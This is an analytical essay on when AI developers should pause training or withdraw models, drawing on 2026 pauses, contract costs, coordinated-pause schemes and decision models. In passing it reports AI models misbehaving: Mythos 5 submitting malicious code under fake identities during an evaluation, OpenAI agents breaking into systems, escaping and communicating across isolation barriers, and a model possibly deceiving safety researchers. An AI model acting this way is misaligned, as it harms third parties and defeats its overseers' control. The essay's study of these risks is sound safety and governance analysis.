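NASA, the American space agency, also had a rule to stop if unsure. Before each space shuttle flight, its contractors had to certify that their equipment was ready. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Unusually cold weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints would be too stiff to work. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

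NASA managers challenged the evidence during a conference call. The rings had been damaged on both warm and cold flights, so temperature didn't seem to explain it. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then reversed the recommendation. A seal failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

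Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. The written rule still required the contractor to show that launching was safe, but the people on the call reversed it. The commission's 1986 report concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". It also described NASA's schedule as too ambitious. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned to fly 24 a year by 1990.

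The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion that evening covered only the flights with damaged rings. The pattern became clear when the commission added the flights without damage. All four of the coldest flights had damage, but only three of roughly 20 warmer ones did. With another day, someone might have made the full comparison.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers were mostly following NASA's normal procedures, not knowingly gambling with lives to please a customer or keep to a schedule. Engineers had found damage to the rings on earlier flights, judged it tolerable, and grown more confident each time a shuttle returned safely. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. On the call, managers demanded numbers because NASA always did, and gave little weight to the engineers' observations of soot in the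 joints. In her account, the pressure to fly influenced decisions through habits that people no longer noticed.

Both accounts are plausible, and they suggest different remedies. If the commission is right about Thiokol's motive, making the person who certifies safety less dependent on the customer would help. If Vaughan is right, an independent person who shares the same habits could make the same mistake. Her account gives an AI company another reason to set its standards before the results arrive. Otherwise, a warning that looked alarming in week one may seem routine by week ten because nothing has gone wrong yet.

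### Would a contract excuse a pause?

Thiokol was worried about a customer's goodwill, but an AI company may also have a contract that penalizes late delivery. Suppose it has agreed to deliver a new model to a hospital group by 1 March and to pay $100,000 for each week of delay. A safety pause that delayed delivery by six weeks would cost the company $600,000.

Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party if events outside its control stop it from performing. A voluntary pause is within the company's control, so an ordinary clause probably wouldn't cover it, even if the pause was sensible. The company could negotiate a right to postpone delivery for up to 90 days on safety grounds, but only before signing. If it promises only access to whatever models it currently offers, releasing a model late wouldn't breach the contract, though the customer may switch to another provider.

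A government order is a much better excuse for not delivering. American law can excuse a seller of goods who complies with an order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. Courts apply a similar principle to services, and access to an AI model is usually a service. But the order has to be what prevents delivery. The June directive on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. An American customer who had been firmly promised access could have argued that the order didn't require this, and Anthropic could have replied that it had no other way to comply. A company that delays a model because officials asked it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, has a weaker excuse because it could have refused.

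An executive who wants to pause may be better off if the government orders the pause, because a company that spots a danger early and stops on its own has less legal protection than one that waits for an order.

Neither kind of pause would necessarily reduce the computing bill. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud service by April 2036 and pay any shortfall. Mint mentions only one way to cancel, a serious breach by Amazon. If the government banned a training run, Amazon could still supply the computers and Anthropic could still pay for them. A court would be unlikely to find that the ban had made the contract pointless, because Anthropic could use the same computers to serve customers.

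A short pause may still cost little under that contract. Spread evenly over ten years, the minimum is about $212 million a week, or $1.3 billion for six weeks. If only the final total counts, Anthropic could spend nothing for six weeks and make up the difference by 2036. Anthropic might not be able to do this if the contract also sets yearly minimums.

An exit clause limits the cost of a longer halt. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic's original computing deal with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month and let either side leave with 90 days' notice, so leaving would have cost about $3.75 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the companies have since expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If the same notice period still applied, leaving would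 cost about $9.3 billion.

Published accounts of the deals omit several of the most important terms: any yearly minimums in the Amazon contract, whether the SpaceX exit right survived, and whether any supplier must accept late payment during a safety halt. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it allocates its computing among training, research and customers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the bill a halt in training would affect.

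### Pausing in the year of a stock market listing

Anthropic delayed a model just before the largest stock market listing on record, so commercial pressure does not always win. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition saying that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow its progress unless the whole industry did, but a month later Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down.

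| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Filed its prospectus, which disclosed a delay to pretraining of more than a month |
| 9 November | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Listed its shares at $83 each |
| 30 November | Announced the pretraining delay as at least six weeks, along with a pause in general releases of new advanced models |

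Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that the delay was already in the prospectus and that nobody outside the company can check the original start date. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but adds that the products earning money this quarter arrived on schedule. The delayed model wouldn't have reached customers for months. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, the November releases should support sales until about May, so investors might not notice the cost of the delay until then.

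Anthropic has also accepted a delay that affected sales sooner. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but four months is a long time for a company whose revenue depends on new models.

The share price is poor evidence of how investors viewed the pause. WPXI reports that it rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. But investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, and Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors punished the company for pausing.

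Commercial pressure may have affected the extent of Anthropic's measures more than the decision to take them. Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the legally required wait Amodei proposes, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and investors' demands for new models. That inference is reasonable, though Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait.

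OpenAI also accepted costs when it paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it could have sold. But the pauses in training followed a break-in and an escape, when continuing would clearly have hurt its reputation too. It could also move many of its processors to other models. It had no share price to protect, since Altman had called a listing this year "ill-advised", according to Yeni Şafak.

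Some of their rivals did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted calls for an industry-wide slowdown, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted the two companies in August. A company that pauses can't count on its competitors to do the same. Still, releasing a model doesn't prove that a company was careless, and Google may have finished its tests.

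The events of 2026 therefore rule out the strongest version of the claim, that no leading company can afford to stop. They are consistent with a weaker version, that companies can afford to pause for a few weeks and prefer to delay work that doesn't affect current sales. Even the weaker version is based on only a handful of pauses at two companies. If staff at other companies asked for a pause and were refused, there may be no public record.

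These companies also had plenty of money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, which raised another $81 billion. But its obligations are growing. EconoTimes reports that they total $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including the $70.7 billion due in the first year. The rest averages about $117 billion a year, while annualized third-quarter revenue was about $67 billion. Unless revenue grows quickly, a six-week delay will be harder for Anthropic to afford in 2029 than it was in 2026.

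## When halting AI is not the safe choice

A company that can afford to stop may still do harm by stopping. Whether a halted AI system is in a safe state depends partly on the people who use it and the companies that compete with its developer. Stopping the system is harmless only if four conditions hold:

1. The system wasn't preventing some other harm.
2. The danger comes from that system, and copies or similar models elsewhere don't pose it too.
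3. Nobody fills the gap with something at least as dangerous.
4. The developer can carry out the halt, and can later end it without creating a new danger.

A halt that fails one of these conditions may still be better than carrying on. If switching off a model lets through attacks that cost $1 million but prevents an accident that would cost $1 billion, the developer should switch it off. The conditions are most useful as a list of harms to check for beforehand.

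### Defenders who use the model

Security teams use AI models to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to its strongest cybersecurity models for this work through Project Glasswing. The programme had about 50 first partners, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Dr. Web's German account, *Claude Mythos 1 Rollout* (2026), reports that they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in six weeks. CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reports that some American banks were taking days to fix flaws that might previously have waited weeks. If a developer withdraws such a model, the remaining flaws stay in the software and attackers keep looking for them.

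The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best available test of this worry. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that, within three days, roughly 100 security professionals had signed an open letter complaining that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Axios later reported nearly 150 signatures in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

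There is less evidence of actual disruption. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people. One said that some analysts at the National Security Agency had learned they would lose the model, and the other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. According to Techzine, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing and then learned that it could no longer have access. But at least some of the roughly 200 Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, the version from April.

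None of these accounts describes an attack that succeeded because the models were off. The new models had been available for only three days, so few teams could have come to depend on them. Many defenders also had more flaws to fix than they could handle. By late May, Glasswing had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them. Some of the reports were recent, and a model can also help write fixes. Still, those projects had enough unfixed flaws to keep them busy for three weeks, even if nobody had found a new one.

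The open letter, as quoted by SC Media, also weakened its own case by describing Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If that is right, most defenders could have switched to another model without losing much. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other and pointed out that Glasswing already kept Mythos out of most defenders' reach. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, argued more convincingly that defenders have to obey a government order and attackers don't, so even a small loss of ability hurts only defenders.

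The clearest lasting drawback appeared after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new safeguards flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Axios reports a wider fear that developers, to avoid a similar order, will remove abilities that defenders need.

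A model that helps defenders can also do harm. In July, during an evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. A developer deciding whether to switch off such a model has to weigh the attacks it might cause against those it might prevent.

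### Hospitals and other users

MarketScale (2026) claims that finance and healthcare companies lost tools built into their daily work when Fable 5 disappeared. The model had been on the market for only three days, so this seems unlikely to have happened on a large scale, and Anthropic kept all its other models available. Suddenly losing a model that staff had used for a year would be a much harder test.

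Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The patients or the workload may also have changed, and this AI analysed images, so the result may not apply to language models. But if the doctors had lost some of their skill, a hospital that loses its AI could do worse than one that never had it.

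Hospitals can prepare for losing the model by having staff regularly work without it and by keeping a second supplier ready. Dependence tends to grow with use, so a developer with doubts about a model has a reason to withdraw it early. A week's notice would give customers time to switch, but the developer can offer it only if the danger is tolerable for another week.

### Copies and similar models

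Switching off one AI system achieves little if others pose the same danger. The June order switched off Fable 5 based on Amazon research in which the model wrote code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Although the demonstration wasn't unique to Fable 5, the ability behind its safeguards may have been, and officials might reasonably have feared that another way around those safeguards would release more of it.

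If thieves have taken a model's files, or the model has copied itself to outside computers, shutting down the developer's own machines won't stop any copies running elsewhere. The developer's copy could help researchers predict what the others will do, so the developer should keep that copy's files on isolated computers instead of deleting them.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined the worst version of this problem, in which an AI has already spread around the world. He considered drastic responses, including shutting down the internet and releasing other AI programs to attack the rogue one. He doubted that these would work reliably, and they could do enormous damage themselves.

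A halt can still help after a model has spread. It stops the developer from making the model more capable, and it cuts off the model's access to the developer's computers, which may be the most powerful ones it can use. Large models need expensive chips, so companies that rent out computers could search for unauthorised copies. But these measures are much less certain to work than stopping a model that is still only on the developer's computers, so the risk of copying is a strong reason to halt early.

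### Rivals who keep going

Three days after the June order, Stan reported that the Chinese company Zhipu was filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. No company can build such a model in three days, so a short halt mainly gives rivals a chance to win customers, while a long one also lets them catch up technically. According to the open letter, the best downloadable Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

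The argument about rivals depends on how careful each company is and how much a pause changes who gets ahead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on which company builds a very powerful AI first. A careful company's AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 2% if the company pauses to make it safer. A careless rival's AI has a 10% chance. Without a pause, the rival has a 20% chance of being first, so the overall risk is 5.2%.

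| Rival's chance of being first if the careful company pauses | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 6.0% |

The pause makes the world safer only if the rival's chance of being first stays below 40%. But if the rival's AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the pause would be worthwhile until the rival's chance of being first reached about 73%. A company considering a pause should therefore be honest about how much more careful it is than its rival, because most companies probably think of themselves as the more careful one.

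The model also assumes that the rival ignores the pause. A rival that fears losing the race may cut safety tests to keep up, and a pause by the leader could relieve some of that pressure. It could also make regulators ask why the rival hasn't paused too. But the rival may instead hurry because it suddenly has a chance to take the lead.

### Stopping together

Rivals could avoid this problem by all stopping at once. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for this. If a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training it and pauses similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the result and take the same steps. During the pause, researchers isolate the model, study why it failed and try to make it safer. Work resumes only when the models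 meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in how much pressure they put on a reluctant company.

| Version | Why developers would pause | What could happen to one that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Bad publicity |
| Joint agreement | A promise to one another | A lawsuit, if the promise is a binding contract |
| Shared auditor | An agreement with one organisation that tests everyone's models | The auditor tells the others, who may sue or resume work |
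| Law | A legal duty | A fine or other penalty |

Nobody has defined how similar a model must be before the scheme requires its developer to pause it. An agreement among rivals to hold back products may also be illegal under competition law, although Alaga and Schuett think a third party could reduce that risk by passing on the warnings. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. The survey shows support for the principle but gives little evidence about whether companies would pause at their own expense.

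The scheme also depends on a model failing its tests. If the results are inconclusive, every company can carry on, unless they have all agreed to count that as a failure.

An agreement among companies wouldn't bind a government's own AI project or a company that never joined. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an international "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They favour using it to halt that work worldwide, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think the work can resume without catastrophe.

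Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the current course is likely to end in extinction. They judge that a halt would leave low risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI, and a moderate risk of locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime. They acknowledge that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

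Their case for building the switch is stronger than their case for using it, because people who oppose a halt today may want one after an accident. But as with the AI Kill Switch Act, AI development would continue if governments couldn't agree to use the switch.

### What builds up during a pause

While training is halted, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep inventing better methods. After a two-year halt, developers could use two years' worth of both in a single training run. AI researchers call the unused capacity a compute overhang. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman gave this overhang as one reason why building AGI sooner might be safer, because improvement would then be more gradual. He has since backed a limit on training until monitoring improves.

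Suppose the largest training run normally uses four times as much computing each year, and all developers pause for two years.

| Growth in available computing during the pause | First run afterwards, compared with the last one before |
|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as before | 16 times as much |
| Twofold a year | 4 times as much |
| None | The same |

Even in the first row, developers don't end up ahead of where they would have been without a pause, because they would have reached 16 times as much computing anyway. But they lose the smaller, intermediate model, which would have used four times as much computing and might have revealed a problem while it was still manageable.

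The nuclear testing moratorium shows that a jump can happen when a pause ends. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. Its scientists had clearly kept preparing during the moratorium. In a pause on AI, much of the new computing capacity would still arrive on schedule, because AI companies have signed contracts that oblige them to keep paying for it.

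But a long pause would probably slow that growth. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell what the chips produce, and investors would hesitate to pay for chips with no permitted use. Researchers also need large experiments to find out whether a new method works, so a ban on large runs would delay some methods. Safety researchers would have two more years to prepare.

Developers can also restart gradually. A rule could limit the first run to four times the size of the previous one and require safety tests before the next increase. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 when it tried smaller runs before its largest one. The rule would need to bind every leading developer, because a company that scaled up gradually could otherwise lose to one that scaled up all at once.

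### Halting only part of the work

A partial halt can avoid some of these harms. The developer might stop making models more capable but continue its safety research, as Anthropic did in November. The people who might solve the problem can then keep working on it. But safety researchers often need to run the suspect model, so exempting their work from the halt can leave the model running. If the model can deceive them, it might also tamper with their results.

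Restricting a model to vetted users keeps it available for defence. When the government first relaxed the June order, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to DW. But such a restriction may exclude people who need the model, such as defenders in Europe.

Vetting users also helps only if the danger comes from them. The AI Security Institute is a highly trustworthy user, but Mythos 5 still submitted malicious code during the institute's evaluation. A developer worried about the model's own behaviour has to limit what the model can access, whoever is using it.

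A developer can also fall back to an older model, either for everyone or only for risky requests. For example, if smaller AI systems called classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

In a hypothetical million requests, 100 are harmful. Loose classifiers stop 95% of the harmful requests and block 1% of the harmless ones. Strict classifiers stop 99% of the harmful requests and block 5% of the harmless ones, so they stop four more harmful requests but block about 40,000 more harmless ones. Customers would probably not tolerate that many refusals, but they might accept a fallback in which a slightly weaker model answers those 40,000 requests.

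The older model has to be safe enough for the requests it receives. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could reproduce the demonstration behind the June order. So this fallback protects against dangerous abilities that only Fable 5 has, but does little about those the two models share.

### The case for a full stop

A partial halt works only if the developer knows which part is dangerous. After an unexplained escape, staff may not know whether the cause was the model, its tools or a flaw in the surrounding software. A full halt doesn't require them to know, and outsiders can check it more easily because they don't have to argue about which experiments count as safety research.

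The case for halting is strongest when the harm from continuing would be irreversible. A company that stops for a week without good reason can restart from its saved files, but if it lets a dangerous model spread beyond its reach, it may never be able to stop the model.

Suppose a company needs a week of tests to find out whether its model is dangerous, and there is a 1% chance that it is. A dangerous model left running that week has a 50% chance of spreading and doing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected cost of leaving the model running is $5 billion. Stopping it for the week costs $1 billion in lost work and $2 billion in damage from attacks it would have prevented, so the company should stop it. If the harm were repairable and came to only $100 billion, the expected cost of leaving the model running would fall to $500 million, and stopping it would cost more than it saved.

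Irreversible harm also weakens the argument that defenders need the model. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days, even after an attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that defenders can keep up with biological weapons in the same way, because these weapons seem much easier to use than to stop. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, its usefulness for finding software flaws would be a poor reason to keep it running.

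This reasoning can justify almost any halt if somebody assumes a large enough disaster, so the probability also needs evidence. A halt can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. The numbers above support stopping for one week because the tests are due to give an answer by then. If they don't, a second week costs another $3 billion, and the company needs a reason to expect that it will learn more.

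## Training, deployment and escalation compared

The losses from a one-week halt that ends with a test result are fairly easy to estimate. A stalled committee has a harder problem because it doesn't know how long the stall will last, and its chosen default may affect the stall's length.

### What each default costs

In a simple model, halting by default causes a loss of *K* + *c* × *T*(halt), where *K* is the one-off loss from stopping and restarting, *c* is the loss for each day spent stopped, and *T*(halt) is the number of days until somebody decides. Proceeding by default causes an expected loss of *p* × *λ* × *D* × *T*(proceed), where *p* is the chance that the activity is dangerous, *λ* is the daily chance of disaster if it is, *D* is the size of the disaster, and *T*(proceed) is the number of days until somebody decides under this default.

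The Friday committee example uses invented numbers, with money in millions of dollars: *K* = 100, *c* = 20, *p* = 0.02, *λ* = 0.01 and *D* = 100,000. Each day of training then has an expected loss of $20 million.

| Default | Cost if the stall lasts 5 days | Cost if it lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops | 200 | 700 |
| Training continues | 100 | 600 |

If the stall lasts equally long either way, continuing always costs 100 less, because stopping has a fixed cost of 100. But suppose the head of research can keep her run going by refusing to settle. A dispute that would have ended in five days under a halt might then last 30, in which case continuing would cost 600 and halting 200. Given a five-day stall under a halt, halting costs less if continuing would stretch the stall past ten days. The same reasoning can favour continuing if the head of security would use a halt to hold out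 for a month.

So a company needs to guess whether its staff would settle a stalled decision sooner if the default were to halt or to continue. People settle sooner when waiting hurts them, and a halt hurts them every day, while a risk does no visible harm until the disaster. OpenAI's two pauses in training in 2026 lasted 14 and 11 days. The American pause on gain-of-function funding lasted about 38 months, and it mainly hurt scientists who couldn't end it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff couldn't go ahead with their work until the training runs met the company's new requirements, however long that took. The teams that want to continue therefore have a reason to do the safety work quickly, but also to declare it finished too early.

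The model slightly overestimates the harm from long stalls because it adds up the daily risks as if the same disaster could happen twice. If the run is dangerous, the exact chance of disaster over 30 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Using this figure lowers the 600 to about 521 and changes nothing else.

### What a stall reveals about the danger

Nobody knows *p* for a new model, but the committee can calculate how high it must be for halting to have the lower expected loss. If the stall would last five days under either default, the threshold is 4%. If continuing would extend the stall to 30 days, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. Members whose estimates of *p* are all above 4%, or all below 0.7%, can agree on a default without agreeing on *p* or on how long the stall would last.

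The relevant *p* is also the probability that a deadlocked run is dangerous, not that an average run is, because the default applies only when the committee is stuck. If dangerous runs produce more worrying evidence, they will split committees more often. If a committee deadlocks over 10% of safe runs and 50% of dangerous ones, and 2% of all runs are dangerous, then about 9% of deadlocked runs are dangerous. The expected loss from continuing rises to about 93 a day, or 463 over five days, so halting has the lower expected loss even if both stalls are equally short.

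This is probably the best argument for stopping on a tie. It doesn't apply when the stall has nothing to do with the model, such as when three members have flu. A company could reasonably write different defaults for a split vote and a missed meeting.

Errors in the estimate can also be correlated. A company might work out *λ* from how rarely its monitors raise an alarm, but a flaw that lets a model escape may also hide the escape. When OpenAI's agents attacked its research systems during the September pause, they found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. An agent that can get help from others is harder to contain than tests on a single agent suggest.

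The comparison also depends on whose losses *D* includes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in mainly to a research model that was only for internal use, so the victim wasn't a customer of that model. The Straits Times reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, it would count the risk of continuing as 2 a day instead of 20. Even a 30-day stall would then look cheaper than a five-day halt. Whoever sets the default should count both the full harm and what a halt costs customers.

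### Keeping options open

These sums leave out what the company will still be able to do next week. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a similar problem with wild land. A developer can build on preserved land later, but can't turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. A chance to learn more about what the land is worth adds to the value of preserving it for now. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and says that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

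An AI company meets all three conditions when it considers publishing a model's files. In another invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it is worth $100 million if it is safe and does $500 million of harm if it is dangerous. Waiting a month reduces the benefit by $10 million.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
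| Wait for a test that settles the question | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |

Economists have two measures of what the company gains. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Here it is 81 − 31, or $50 million. The option value used in investment theory is the net gain from waiting, here 81 − 40, or $41 million. The second is the one to use for a default, because it deducts the cost of the delay.

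If the company keeps the files and can withdraw the model after $20 million of harm, releasing it now is worth $88 million, so it shouldn't wait. The chance of danger is the same in both cases. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes a real release that nobody could undo. After Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, came out, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely.

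Waiting doesn't always preserve an option, though. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on business adoption of AI, notes that a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limited loss and a meaningful decision still to come. A pause with no scheduled review has no such decision. For the industry as a whole, even the right to act later is doubtful. Anthropic's Jack Clark told the BBC in June that AI had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026).

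The same paper adds a pilot as a third choice, in which a business spends a little to learn before it commits. That may be better than waiting if the missing facts only appear in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this trade-off in *Technology Speed Limits*. A company learns both by scaling up a technology, which it can't reverse, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The company may also care too little about harm to others. They prove that a cap on how far it may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

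The committee could apply a speed limit by letting a disputed run continue only to its next checkpoint. This would produce some evidence while preserving the option of halting. The proof assumes that a regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, both of which are hard in AI. It also doesn't establish how far apart the checkpoints should be.

### When a halt should end

Once a run has stopped, the company has already paid most of *K*, so that part shouldn't influence how long the halt lasts. The halt should end when another day would cost more than the combined value of the danger it avoids and what the company is likely to learn. In the committee's case, the daily cost and the danger avoided are both 20, so a second day is justified only if the company expects to learn something from it.

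Either side of that comparison can change. If tests would catch 80% of dangerous models and never flag a safe one, a clean result lowers *p* from 2% to about 0.4%. Work should then resume, because each further day of the halt would cost 20 and avoid a loss of only about 4. Costs can also rise as customers leave and rivals catch up. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a competitive cost. If a halt costs 10 on its first day and 1 more each day after that, the daily cost passes 20 on day 12. That would be a sensible expiry date if the committee expected to learn nothing by then.

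*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates state hazard, the danger of having today's model around, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops only the step hazard. Pausing for another month is worthwhile if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained that month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard during the pause. If *m* is zero, the pause only adds danger.

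Gan applies this formula to an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In his main scenario, a month's pause is most valuable at the start and does more harm than good from about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little further hazard lies ahead. But if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time for a year-long pause moves to about month nine. The inputs are one research group's judgements and Gan's assumptions, so the specific months mean little. The formula is more useful, because supporters of a pause have to state what they expect to learn in order to apply it.

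When two rivals pause together, time also makes cheating easier. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it waits two years to resume, it needs under six, because its supply of computing has kept growing. Deterring it therefore takes more and more monitoring, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that Anthropic has conceded that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", so the case where monitoring is costly deserves attention.

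### Five decisions about a model

If a stall lasts *T* days under either default, halting costs less when the expected daily loss from proceeding is more than *c* + *K*/*T*. The figures below are again invented, in millions of dollars, and assume a five-day stall.

| Decision | One-off cost of halting | Daily cost of halting | Daily risk that justifies a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | 0 | 20 | 20 |
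| Continuing a run | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Beginning internal use | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First release | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Keeping a released model available | 1,000 | 30 | 230 |

The risk needed to justify withdrawing a model is nearly eight times the risk needed to justify not releasing the same model, because customers have built their work around it after release. A company that expects its decision to stall should therefore try to have the stall happen before release.

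**Starting a run.** A model knows almost nothing on the first day of pretraining, so starting a disputed run poses little danger in itself. The better reason to require permission is that a run is expensive to stop once it has begun, and its supporters can then gain by stalling. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use, according to UA.News. A provisional start could still be reasonable if the run would stop automatically well before the model could do harm.

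**Continuing a run.** The model's access to outside systems matters more here than how far the run has progressed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut off its frontier models from research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then examined the jobs one by one. Stopping all jobs and restoring permission for each one separately is a good default for runs with tools, though OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays". People can reasonably disagree about the default for a run with no outside access. Continuing to the next checkpoint carries little risk if the isolation works, but the September escape began with a configuration error that nobody had noticed.

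OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal deployment of a model built to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access. The case can support either waiting or proceeding, because the tests were too weak to clear the model, but more waiting might not have exposed the failures. A small pilot with a set end date fits both points. OpenAI also built a monitor that can pause a session until the user reviews it and decides whether to continue. That works for small mistakes, but a user who badly wants the result shouldn't clear a serious alert.

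OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, so the first release should wait until those safeguards are finished. If the company hosts the model, a long stall can do more harm than a release it could quickly reverse, so a deadline for a reasoned answer makes sense. If the model's files would be downloadable, the lack of an answer by a deadline should never count as approval.

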